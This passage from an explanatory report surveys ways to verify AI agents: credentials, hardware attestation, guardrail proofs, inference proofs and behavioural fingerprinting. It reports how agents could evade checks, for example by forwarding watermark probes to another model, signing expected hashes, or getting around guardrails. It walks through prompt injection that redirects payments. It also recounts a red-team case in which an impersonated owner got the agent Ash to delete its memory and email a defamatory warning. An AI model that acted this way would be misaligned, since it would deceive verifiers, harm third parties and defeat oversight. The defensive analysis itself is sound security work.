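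Before signing a credential, the issuer calls each tool that the agent claims to have and scores the agent on a benchmark. It also checks which model the agent uses by sending a fresh prompt and looking for a watermark in the answer. A watermark is a pattern that the model's developer has built into the output and that anyone can detect with public information. An agent can pass the watermark test by forwarding the prompt to a watermarked model and returning its answer, then run on a different model once it has the credential.

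When two agents meet, the holder presents its credentials and signs the verifier's nonce. The verifier checks the signature using the public key in the holder's DID document. It also checks that it trusts the issuers, that the credentials belong to this holder, and that none has expired.

The protocol then adds two challenges that test the agent's current state. In the first, the readiness probe, the holder has to use its tools before a deadline. In one example, it must return a summary of a text, the text's SHA-256 hash and the current date. The verifier checks that the hash matches exactly and uses a language model to judge whether the rest of the answer agrees with the tools' output. The response time also gives a rough idea of how busy the holder is.

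The second challenge, the context consistency check, compares the two agents' memories of their conversation. Each agent puts its copy into a standard format and computes a hash, and the holder signs its result. If the hashes differ, one side has lost or changed part of the conversation, for example after a restart.

The threat model lets an adversary control any number of agents and the network between them. It assumes that the controller and the issuer create identities and issue credentials honestly. This assumption still holds when a fraudster registers his own agent under its correct identity.

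*AgentDID* includes a proof that an adversary has only a negligible chance of forging an identity or a state. The identity argument is conventional and convincing, since nobody can sign the nonce without the operational key. The state argument is much weaker. It defines readiness by what the verifier can observe, so an agent counts as ready even if another machine answers the probe for it. For the context check, *AgentDID* argues that a cheat would have to forge a signature or find two conversations with the same hash. But a dishonest holder has its own signing key and a copy of the conversation, so it can compute and sign the expected hash whatever text its model is processing.

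An honest holder can pass this check even while someone else controls it. The supplier's agent can hash only the messages it has seen, so the comparison would not include a trade newsletter that hijacked the dealer's agent. The check is useful for finding lost memory, but a verifier shouldn't use it to test for hijacking.

The measured overhead is modest. Registration took 15.37 seconds on an Ethereum test network and would have cost about $0.88 at the main network's average prices from December 2024 to November 2025. A credential takes up 1.23 kilobytes. A full run of the protocol took about 13.5 seconds. Identity authentication accounted for about 6.5 seconds of that, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The readiness probe took about as long as authentication, and the context check took less than a second.

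Those times stayed stable as the number of simultaneous pairs rose from 1 to 50, while throughput rose from 0.07 to 3.25 runs per second. The largest test involved 100 agents, which is little evidence about the millions discussed in the paper. The experiments measured only cost and speed, and no attacker tried to pass the checks. Thirteen seconds is acceptable before an advance payment but slow for a price request.

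### Authentication, delegation and authorisation

Authentication establishes which key holder sent a message. A user or organisation uses delegation to let an agent act on their behalf, usually within limits. Authorisation is the decision to allow a particular act. An agent can authenticate itself without having a delegation from anyone, and an agent with a valid delegation may still attempt a payment that the delegation doesn't cover.

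The Web Bot Auth draft gives an example of the first gap. Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature and sends the request to a website with both signatures. The website can confirm that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature. As Meunier and Major point out, this does not show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

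Many services handle delegation with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access through a token. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth works well for a single step, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several steps, in which each agent's grant to the next should narrow the permissions.

A working standard of that kind would still leave a problem. Suppose Maria, who manages purchasing at the bicycle supplier, wants tubing for the next production run. In this invented case, every party signs its statement and attaches the earlier ones:

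| Signer | Signed statement | Within the previous grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | The purchasing agent may buy tubing for up to €5,000 | Starting point |
| Purchasing agent | The sourcing agent may order tubing for up to €4,000 | Yes |
| Sourcing agent | The payment agent may pay a €2,000 tubing deposit to account X | Yes |
| Payment agent | Transfer €2,000 to account X | Yes |

While comparing sellers, the sourcing agent read a page with a planted instruction to use account X, which belongs to a thief, for all deposits. Maria has lost €2,000 on a payment she never wanted, even though the bank can check all four signatures and confirm that no agent exceeded its limit. Her signature covers only a purpose and a maximum amount, and the payment to the thief fits both.

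Maria could have restricted payments to sellers she already knew. That would have stopped this transfer, but it would also have prevented the agent from buying from new sellers, and she may use an agent for that purpose. She could also sign the final payment herself after checking the recipient through another channel. Her signature would authorise a single act instead of delegating generally, but this takes her time. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that the human-consent procedure in one OpenID Foundation proposal can keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take. A company would have to reserve such approvals for payments large or unusual enough to justify the interruption.

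### An agent that trusted a display name

Signed credentials help only if something checks them. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave on a private Discord server. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and had email accounts and access to their machines' files. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes what happened when a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent named Ash.

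The researcher first changed their display name to "Chris", the owner's name, in a channel where Ash had already refused their suspicious requests. A Discord user ID stays the same when the display name changes, and Ash noticed that the ID was not the owner's and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no access to the earlier conversation there and inferred from the name and tone that it was talking to its owner. It followed orders to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and description of its character. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

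In a later test, Shapira used the same trick to pose as Chris and report a fabricated emergency about a named person. Ash emailed a defamatory warning about that person to its full mailing list and to others outside it.

The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but the researchers did not try to measure how often. Several of them had failed to impersonate the owner before one found the private-channel method. The researchers had also ignored OpenClaw's recommendation to keep untrusted people away from an agent's communication channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. It would be safer for the harness to check the ID before any privileged action, because the check would then not depend on the model's memory or on whether someone can persuade it.

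### The container objection and the lesson of email

Otsuka and colleagues object that such methods authenticate only the container, and this objection applies to all these schemes, even when a program does every check correctly. A Web Bot Auth signature identifies a published key, and a SPIFFE certificate identifies a process. A DID credential can name a model, but the name may be out of date. None of these credentials covers the text that the agent has read since the credential was issued.

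Supporters of the standards can answer that signatures have a narrower purpose. They make it harder to impersonate someone else, and they give a verifier a name to block and an operator a key to revoke. Email is a good test of this defence because it adopted similar measures much earlier.

Three mechanisms protect the sender's domain in an email. With SPF, a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs the message, and the receiver fetches the public key from the domain's records, much as in Web Bot Auth. With DMARC, the owner of the domain in the visible sender address tells receivers how to handle mail that fails both checks for that domain, such as by rejecting it.

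These measures made it harder to forge an exact domain when its owner set a strict policy and the receiver enforced it, but spam and phishing continued. A spammer can register a new domain and sign every message correctly, and a thief who breaks into a real account can send mail that passes all three checks. Other attackers put a familiar display name in front of an unrelated address, the trick that fooled Ash. Some spammers get a reputable provider to sign one message and then send copies to thousands of people, which resembles the reuse of a minimal Web Bot Auth signature.

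A valid signature can count for little in a spam filter's score. When McKenna (2025) sent a message titled *Re: Thank you and follow up* to the working group's mailing list, the receiving server scored it for spam, with 5 points as the threshold for flagging it. The DKIM tests together lowered the score by 0.2 points and the SPF pass by 0.001, while a statistical test for spam lowered it by 1.9. This is one message on one server, but the weights make sense if spammers can sign their mail too.

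The defence about impersonation therefore holds only if sites stop accepting unsigned requests at face value. Until they do, an impostor can leave out the signature and type the supplier's name into the User-Agent line. Meunier and Major write that a website can learn nothing about the sender from an unsigned request. DMARC works because it lets a domain owner tell receivers to reject mail that fails the checks, but the Web Bot Auth draft has no equivalent instruction. Email providers were slow to enforce authentication. DKIM became a proposed internet standard in 2007, but Google and Yahoo began to require authentication from bulk senders only in 2024.

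The Web Bot Auth draft defines no revocation mechanism. An operator whose key has leaked can remove it from the directory, but a website may keep accepting the key until its stored copy of the directory expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. SPIFFE limits the damage by giving credentials short lifetimes, and *AgentDID* does so through changes to the DID document. A website can always block an address itself, but the blocked party can return under a new one, as spammers do when they change domains. If an injected instruction hijacks an agent, withdrawing its key does not help until someone notices the hijacking.

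Commercial products already treat agent signatures much as spam filters treat DKIM. Biometric Update reports that the fraud-prevention company Seon checks Web Bot Auth signatures and lets customers combine the result with data on the visitor's device, network address and behaviour. A valid signature from an unfamiliar domain should carry little weight. But if a metals dealer has signed every invoice for two years and the next one arrives unsigned with a new bank account, the missing signature can be a strong warning sign.

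## Attestation: proving what software an agent runs

A certificate can name the metals dealer, but it doesn't show whether the dealer's agent runs the model and software that the dealer claims. Remote attestation can provide evidence that it does. The machine that runs the agent computes a hash of the program, and its hardware signs the hash with a key that the operator should not be able to reach. Most schemes use an enclave, or trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's other software. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprints and keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

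### How remote attestation works

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure for a public program *f* that takes an input *x* and returns a response *r*. The program may also use a secret input, such as an operator's system prompt, that the verifier never sees. With a nonce *n* added to keep the report fresh, the procedure has five steps:

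1. The enclave loads *f*, and the hardware records a measurement *m*, which is a hash of the program.
2. The verifier sends the input *x* and the nonce *n*.
3. The program computes *r* and asks the hardware for a report that includes *d*, a hash of the nonce, the input and the response.
4. The hardware signs *m* and *d* with its attestation key. A chain of certificates links this key to a company such as Intel or AWS.
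5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, compares *m* with the value it expects, and recomputes *d* from its own nonce, its input and the response it received.

```
Verifier → Enclave:   n, x
Enclave → Verifier:   r, report, signature

The report contains:  m = Hash(program)
                      d = Hash(n, x, r)
```

If the operator changes the program, *m* changes. If he changes the response after the program produces it, *d* no longer matches. If he sends an old report, the nonce is wrong. The verifier can rely on *d* only because *m* identifies a known program. A different program could report the hash of any text, even text it had not produced.

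An operator could still forward one request to an attested machine and handle the rest of the conversation on another. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which prevents this by including the hash of a fresh public key in the signed report. The user and the attested machine use that key to set up encryption, so no other machine can read the user's later requests.

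The verifier also has to know which value of *m* to expect. If the program is open source and always compiles to the same file, the verifier can compute the hash itself. Otherwise it needs the value from someone who has examined the program, and what it can conclude from a match depends on how good that examination was.

The IETF published RFC 9334, a general architecture for remote attestation, in January 2023. The Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for the signed statements used in attestation, followed in 2025, according to the references in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026). Neither standard specifies which parts of an AI agent these statements must cover.

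### Which parts of the agent the report covers

A hash of the program file describes an ordinary program fairly completely. An agent's behaviour also depends on things the operator can load later, and the operator can change anything the report omits without affecting the measurement.

| Part missing from the report | What the dealer could change unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Replace the model with a cheaper one, or with one trained to deceive buyers |
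| Harness | Remove a payment limit, or edit messages after the model has written them |
| System prompt | Order the model to collect deposits and stall |
| Tools | Install a stock-checking tool that always reports tubing in stock |
| Memory | Delete a complaint, or insert an agreement that the supplier never made |

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes, for example, that an agent in an attested enclave can still acquire new tools without anyone outside noticing.

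The system prompt is hard to cover because operators usually keep it secret. A report can include a hash of the prompt, which lets the supplier check whether the prompt has changed since the last order. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt's instructions, so someone the supplier trusts would have to read the prompt itself.

Memory is hard to attest because it changes with every conversation, so a verifier has no fixed value to compare it against. Omega stores an agent's long-term memory as an encrypted log with a counter, so it can detect if the cloud operator alters an entry or restores an older copy. This doesn't rule out that the agent recorded something false in the first place.

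Even the weights can be hard to measure on a small device. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the enclaves in Arm-based devices offer only 10 to 32 megabytes of protected memory. Its method enlarges this space and checks a few layers of the model at a time. The device's manufacturer first adjusts each layer so that its output carries a watermark. While the model runs, the enclave copies in randomly chosen layers, feeds them stored inputs, and blocks the model if a watermark is incomplete.

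If a model has *L* layers, an attacker has replaced *t* of them, and each check samples *k*, the chance of evading *j* checks is

P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^j,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 32 layers, four of them replaced and four sampled each time, the attacker evades one check 57% of the time but ten checks only about 0.4% of the time.

*AttestLLM* is meant for manufacturers who want to stop resellers from installing other models, and its enclave acts on the attestation result locally. It assumes that the operating system is trustworthy. A verifier checking a stranger's agent can't assume this, because the stranger normally controls the operating system.

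### When the enclave calls an outside model

Many commercial agents use an API to call a model run by a provider such as OpenAI. An enclave around the harness then does not cover the model, which writes the messages and chooses the actions.

The measured program can specify the API it calls and check the provider's certificate, so the verifier can confirm that the text went to the real provider. The verifier still can't tell which model the provider ran or whether the provider added its own instructions. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that enclaves suit agents with local models, but that covering an outside model would require the provider to change its serving system.

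*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* suggests rerunning the declared model on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. This requires the provider's cooperation and a model whose outputs are repeatable enough to compare. Statistical tests can also detect a substituted model from its answers, though with less certainty.

A supplier that trusts OpenAI and suspects only the metals dealer may accept this gap, because a fraudulent dealer cannot easily make OpenAI serve a different model. But the supplier has to check which addresses the measured program can call, because one of them might be the dealer's own server.

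### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues use attestation to prove that a particular guardrail checked a response. A guardrail is a program or model that screens an agent's messages or tool calls. Operators can falsely claim to use one, and their customers can't inspect the agent because its prompts and design are trade secrets.

In Proof-of-Guardrail, a public wrapper program contains the guardrail and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent. The enclave measures the wrapper at startup but not the private agent, which the operator loads afterward. For each request, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and returns the response with a signed report. Anyone with the public code can check the report, and the operator reveals nothing about the agent.

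Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw agents in AWS's Nitro Enclaves and put one agent on Telegram, where users could request an attestation report in the chat. The agent called its model, GPT-5.1, over an API. Its content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, also ran outside the enclave, through the OpenRouter service. The report therefore covered the code that requested and used the safety verdict, but not the machine that produced the verdict.

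The team simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These trials tested whether the software had been built correctly. None attacked the hardware or tried to get harmful text past an intact guardrail.

Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Jin and colleagues report an average of 34%, which matches the mean of their two content-safety measurements, but the mean of all four measurements is 30%. Producing a report added about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The machine's hourly cost rose 18.5-fold, from $0.0104 to $0.192, because the whole guardrail runtime has to fit in the enclave's memory. A metals dealer could easily afford the resulting bill of about $140 a month, up from $8, but a hobbyist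 might not.

The guardrail's accuracy is a bigger problem. On a set of chat messages called ToxicChat, 59% of the items that Llama Guard 3 flagged really were unsafe (its precision, *P*), and it flagged 54% of all the unsafe items (its recall, *R*). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56.

A valid report can thus confirm that a response passed through a filter that misses almost half of the unsafe content.

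Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety, partly because the filter makes errors. A malicious operator can also try different wordings against a private copy of the open-source guardrail until one passes. The unmeasured agent runs in the same enclave as the guardrail, so an agent that can execute commands there might bypass it. Jin and colleagues recommend that the wrapper accept only prompts, not executable code, from the operator.

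Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gives false advice with a valid proof. The tubing fraud is even easier because the offer contains nothing toxic. They also tested Loki, a guardrail that checks facts by searching the web, but a web search is unlikely to show whether a dealer has tubing in its warehouse.

### Omega and Agent Trust Infrastructure

Omega covers much more of the agent. It runs the agents in a protected virtual machine and the model on a protected graphics processor (GPU), so the model's answers also come from inside the attested system. This works only with models whose weights someone is willing to load into Omega, which in practice means open-weight models or a company's own models.

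Omega builds its evidence in layers. The processor measures a small monitor program before the virtual machine starts. The monitor and the firmware then measure each component as it loads and compare the measurement with a reference value. The GPU supplies its own signed report. When a user submits a task, Omega measures the agent's code, the model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model), the policies, the input and the result, and ties these measurements to the user's nonce.

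Omega reuses the measurements of components that have not changed, a method Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. Giving each agent its own protected virtual machine would be slow, since one took about 18 seconds to start. Omega also enforces rules on the agents from a separate, more privileged part of the machine. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent could call only a market-data tool and a single analyst agent, regardless of what its model wrote.

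Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as measured once Omega has validated it, and they don't defend against a later compromise. The external tools and services an agent calls are also outside the protected machine.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* proposes checking some of the same parts with much weaker evidence. Before an agent's model runs, a program compares the model, one tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions. The paper tested this with 14 kinds of attack and five models. The check raised the share of model swaps that the simulated organisations stopped from 0% to 100%, and the share of altered system prompts from 27% to 100%. Without the check, model swaps succeeded because the substitute model simply did the work.

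All eight organisations in the simulation ran in one process on one computer, and the checks compared configurations without signed reports or hardware verification. The results show that such comparisons catch unauthorised changes when the measurements are accurate, but they don't establish that a stranger's measurements are accurate. The software package released with the proposal does use signed reports, but the agent's own host produces them, so an attacker who controls the host can report the approved configuration while running another.

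The organisation that runs the agent also decides which configuration counts as approved, so a fraudster could register a prompt that tells the model to collect deposits, run exactly that prompt, and pass the check. The scheme is useful to an honest dealer that wants to know whether someone has altered its agent, and to customers who already trust that dealer.

### Responses signed by the model's provider

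Messages between a model and its harness often pass through a relay, a service that forwards requests to several providers. People usually use relays to save money or avoid regional restrictions. A relay has to decrypt the messages to forward them, so it can also change them. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 428 relays, in which nine injected code into responses and 17 accessed login details that the researchers had planted.

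Suppose the supplier's purchasing agent uses a relay, and its model requests a €2,000 payment to the dealer. If the relay changes the account number, the harness pays the thief because it can't detect the change. Luo and colleagues tested this kind of attack in programming tasks. In one set, the relay's changes removed a security property from 99.7% of the solutions that still passed their public tests.

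Their defence, called sign-c, has the provider sign the parts of a response that cause actions. If *q* is the request and *c* the model's tool calls, the provider signs

b = (session, turn, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))).

*H* is a hash function, and κ puts a message into a standard form. For a response, κ keeps only the tool calls, with their identifiers and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. The relay can therefore rearrange the fields without invalidating the signature, but it can't change the account number without invalidating it. A small program beside the harness checks the signature before the harness acts. This program is already set up to expect signed responses from this provider, so the relay can't avoid the check by removing the signature.

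In the tests, sign-c blocked every altered response, rejected no unaltered ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. It works only if the provider takes part, and it does not sign ordinary prose.

The supplier learns less if it receives such a signature from the dealer's agent. It would know that the provider had issued a particular tool call, but the dealer's harness might have ignored that call and made another. Luo and colleagues exclude both malicious agent software and a malicious provider from their threat model. The supplier would also have to trust the provider's claim about which model had run. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

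### Cryptographic proofs of inference

With a proof of inference, the verifier doesn't have to trust the provider or a chip manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights *W*, a short string that prevents it from switching to other weights unnoticed. It then sends each response *y* with a proof that *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, ρ), where *F* is the model's computation, *x* is the full prompt, and ρ is the random seed used to choose words.

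Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. Recomputing *C* the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications. A verifier can instead choose a random list of numbers *v* and compare *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*, which takes about 3*n*². If *C* is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. Proof systems apply related checks to the whole model and use cryptographic commitments so that the verifier doesn't need the weights.

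Such proofs need exact arithmetic, but ordinary inference rounds its numbers, and the result can depend on the hardware and the number of requests processed together. The provider therefore has to serve a version of the model that uses only integers. In Solberg (2026), *Sable*, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text.

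The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) called them impractical and cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve in November 2026, the same month Solberg published *Sable*. The table's figures for FlashProve's speed, size and checking time come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

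| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| GPU time compared with running the model | About 72 times; 94 at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
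| Time to check on one processor core or thread | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The GPU-time ratios are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a fast commercial-style server and Sable's is its own integer engine. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is little to add to an advance payment but a lot to add to every message in a long negotiation. The delay may be a bigger problem than the cost. According to Solberg, FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together, and at that rate a full batch takes almost four minutes.

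Both systems have limits that matter for agents. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve covers only deterministic output, whereas many services choose words partly at random. Sable covers random choice, but about 20,000 of its proofs reveal enough about the computation to expose closed weights. FlashProve remains a research prototype, and UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying TechCrunch, says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

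Song's proposal avoids the integer version by checking random samples of the computation as the provider runs it, allowing for rounding. Song chose the default settings to catch a provider that switches entirely to a cheaper model, but a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. One demonstrated proof, for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

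A proof of inference also covers only the model's part of the agent. To check an ordinary proof, the supplier would need the full prompt, including the dealer's system prompt. Song's design can hide that prompt behind a commitment, but it explicitly doesn't verify that outside tools return true results. If a stock-checking tool falsely reports 500 metres of tubing, the dealer can still prove that the right model wrote an offer based on that report.

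### Trust in the hardware and its owner

Hardware attestation depends on a signing key inside the machine. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a report that names any software, and the report will pass all the verifier's checks. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers had extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines with equipment costing less than $1,000. With their attack, TEE.fail, they could then also defeat the protection of Nvidia's confidential GPUs.

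*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a related attack to the way current processors encrypt memory, which manufacturers can fix only by changing the hardware. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Both attacks require physical access to the machine, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that uses only software to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors.

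Attacks that require physical access are less of a concern when a company rents an enclave in a guarded data centre than when a stranger presents a report, because the stranger may own the machine. The supplier therefore needs to know who holds the hardware as well as who made it. With Nitro Enclaves, AWS runs the machines and vouches for the reports, so the supplier has to trust AWS but not the dealer's physical security. Omega relies on protection technology from AMD and Nvidia and excludes physical attacks from its threat model, so its reports would be weak evidence if the machine were in the dealer's own office.

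A verifier can't tell from a report alone that it was signed with a stolen key. It relies on the manufacturer or cloud company to learn of the theft and revoke the key's certificate. Proofs of inference avoid this dependence, which is the main reason to use them even though they require more computation.

### An approved agent that reads a planted instruction

Suppose the dealer is honest and its attestation is as complete as possible. The supplier's security adviser has approved the model, the harness, the system prompt and the tools, and they all run in an enclave in a guarded data centre. The agent then reads the trade newsletter with the planted line and sends an invoice with the thief's account number. The hardware signs a report on the invoice, and the report is correct, because none of the measured files has changed and the approved software did produce that invoice.

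The *Agent Trust Infrastructure* tests included this kind of attack. The simulated organisations stopped 51% of prompt injections with no defences and 52% with all defences on. The rate varied much more by model. Without a defence that targeted injection, two of the five models never stopped the attack, and another stopped it 93% of the time. Knowing which model the dealer runs would therefore help the supplier estimate the risk, if someone has tested that model.

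A report that covers every input would also include a hash of the newsletter, which could help an investigator with a copy of the newsletter prove what the agent had read. But the supplier can't find a hidden instruction in a hash, and the dealer may be unwilling to share everything its agent reads. AEGIS, a system described in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), instead attests whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorised job.

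Attestation is more useful here if the approved harness contains a rule that the model can't override. For example, the dealer's harness could copy the bank account number onto every invoice from a fixed record inside the measured program and ignore any account number that the model writes. The supplier could then conclude from a valid report that the newsletter had not changed the account, as long as the supplier trusts the hardware and the code has no flaw that lets the model bypass the rule. The hijacked agent could still misstate the price or promise tubing that the dealer doesn't have, unless the harness checks those too.

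## Identifying the model and harness from behaviour

Attestation requires suitable hardware and an operator willing to use it. Without attestation, the verifier can still try to recognise an unknown agent's model and harness by their behaviour. A pattern of behaviour that makes this possible is called a fingerprint. A fingerprint match is weaker evidence than a signed report because it only identifies the closest of the known candidates, but the agent doesn't have to cooperate and may not notice.

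The fingerprints a verifier can use depend on its access to the agent. The supplier's purchasing agent can question the dealer's agent while they negotiate. A company that rents a model for its own harness can set the model a task and record every step. A website usually just watches an agent click through its pages.

Asking an agent which model it runs often doesn't produce the correct name. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models ten times each which model they were, and only 20 of the 250 answers named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered gpt-4o-mini every time, and Claude-Sonnet-5 answered GPT-5 every time.

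LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) is a more reliable method. It sends eight chosen queries to an application and passes the answers to a classifier trained to tell known models apart. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) reports that LLMmap is over 95% accurate on 42 model versions. However, LLMmap needs direct access to the model's answers, and an agent in the middle of a task may reject unrelated questions as an attack.

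### Questions without a right answer

Yan and colleagues' system, CAPTA, gets around this by presenting its questions as a CAPTCHA. When an agent requests something from a service, such as a weather forecast, it must first answer multiple-choice questions about arbitrary preferences. Asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and GPT-5.6-Luna always chose blue. A maths problem would reveal less, because models of similar ability give the same correct answer.

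Small changes in a question's wording can change models' answers. When asked which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, four models chose the lion every time. When asked simply to choose an African animal, one still chose the lion, while the others mostly chose the giraffe, the elephant and the zebra.

To find useful questions, Yan and colleagues had language models write 275 candidates and had seven models list possible answers to each. A question scores well if the models list different answers. If *V* is the set of valid answers to question *q*, *G* is the group of models, and *f*(*o*) is the number of models that listed answer *o*, the score is

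D(q) = 1 − (1/|V|) × Σ f(o)/|G|,

where the sum runs over all answers in *V*. If every model lists the same answers, the score is 0. The five lowest-ranked questions all scored 0, but one answer to such a question still identified the right one of seven models 30% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Models can list the same answers and still prefer different ones. The five highest-ranked questions reached 47%.

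The set of options also needs work. Four models asked to pick a shape for board-game tokens all chose the meeple, a small wooden figure. With the meeple removed, each model had a different favourite. A list of 30 options has about a billion possible subsets, too many to test, so CAPTA has a language model remove options in up to 12 rounds. After each removal, the seven models answer again. The change stays if at least two of three measures improve:

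- how much an answer reveals about which model gave it
- how often a single answer would identify the model
- how strongly each model prefers one option

This raised the accuracy of the highest-ranked questions from 47% to 73% and that of the lowest-ranked from 30% to 40%.

CAPTA then puts each finished question to every candidate model about 50 times and counts the answers. If model *m* chose option *o* in *c* of *T* trials, and the question has *J* options, the estimated probability is

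P(o | m) = (c + 1) / (T + J).

For each candidate, CAPTA multiplies the probabilities of the unknown agent's answers under that candidate. It then selects the candidate with the highest product.

### An example with three questions

Suppose the supplier knows that the dealer's agent runs either GPT-5.6-Luna or Claude-Sonnet-5. Yan and colleagues published counts from 20 trials for three suitable questions:

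| Question | Options | GPT-5.6-Luna | Claude-Sonnet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an African animal | 6 | giraffe 20 | elephant 18, giraffe 2 |
| Choose a shape for a game token | 6 | knight 19, cube 1 | thimble 20 |
| Choose a colour of the rainbow | 7 (assumed) | blue 20 | blue 20 |

The dealer's agent answers giraffe, knight and blue. The products are

```
GPT-5.6-Luna:      21/26 × 20/26 × 21/27  ≈  0.48
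Claude-Sonnet-5:    3/26 ×  1/26 × 21/27  ≈  0.0035
```

These answers are 140 times more probable from GPT-5.6-Luna, a likelihood ratio of 140. The giraffe contributes a factor of 7 and the knight a factor of 20. Blue contributes a factor of 1 because both models always chose it.

The formula adds 1 to every count so that no option gets a probability of zero. Suppose the agent had answered giraffe, thimble and blue. GPT-5.6-Luna never chose the thimble in 20 trials, so without the added 1 the product of its probabilities would be zero, and no later answer could change that. But 20 trials are too few to rule an option out, since a model that picks the thimble 10% of the time has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of never picking it in 20 trials. With the added counts, the three answers favour Claude-Sonnet-5 by only 3 to 1. If the supplier repeats the animal question and gets the giraffe again, the combined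 evidence favours GPT-5.6-Luna by 7 to 3.

Multiplying assumes the answers are independent given the model. If an instruction in the harness shifts several answers at once, the product overstates the evidence. The ratio also compares only the two listed candidates, so if the dealer uses a third model, the calculation will still pick one of the two.

### How well the questions work

CAPTA used ten questions to identify a model from 25 candidates and was right 99.0% of the time. Grok-4.5 and Grok-4.6 were the hardest to separate, and CAPTA confused them with each other about one time in twenty. It needed 21 questions to reach 99% accuracy for every model.

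Those tests put the questions directly to the models. A second experiment put them to seven models through four harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, Cline and DeepSeek Harness) during a weather request. Across the 28 combinations, CAPTA's accuracy averaged 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30 answers, three to each question. The task was easier in one respect, because CAPTA had only seven candidates to choose from.

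Accuracy also varied by harness, which the average does not show. After ten answers, CAPTA recognised Claude-Sonnet-5 every time in Hermes Agent but only 67.1% of the time in OpenClaw. OpenClaw adds a notice that external content is untrusted, which Yan and colleagues suspect changed the model's choices. With thirty answers, the OpenClaw rate rose to 96.5%.

A verifier on an open platform will also encounter models it has no reference for. CAPTA can label a model unknown if the match is too poor. One test used references for 20 models and included five models without references. When the threshold was set to reject known models about 5% of the time, CAPTA recognised unknown models as unknown 89.9% of the time and named known models correctly 94.7% of the time. When the threshold rejected known models only 1% of the time, CAPTA recognised unknown models 79.7% of the time and otherwise gave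 them the name of another model. The best remedy is to add references for new models quickly, which costs between $4.50 and $16.90 each in model use.

### Traps that collect a fingerprint

A defender cannot question an agent that is breaking into a server. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) develops honeypots for identifying the software behind such an attack. Honeypots can also test whether an agent will attack at all. The title refers to a biblical story in which the pronunciation of "shibboleth" revealed a speaker's identity.

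One of the traps is a decoy server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The server appears to hold keys and passwords for electrical substations. An agent has to state which model it runs before it can open a session, and it has to write several short texts, including a log entry and a risk assessment, before it can get the keys. Both steps look like ordinary company procedure.

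Pasquini and colleagues call each such point of interaction a gate and define its discriminative power as

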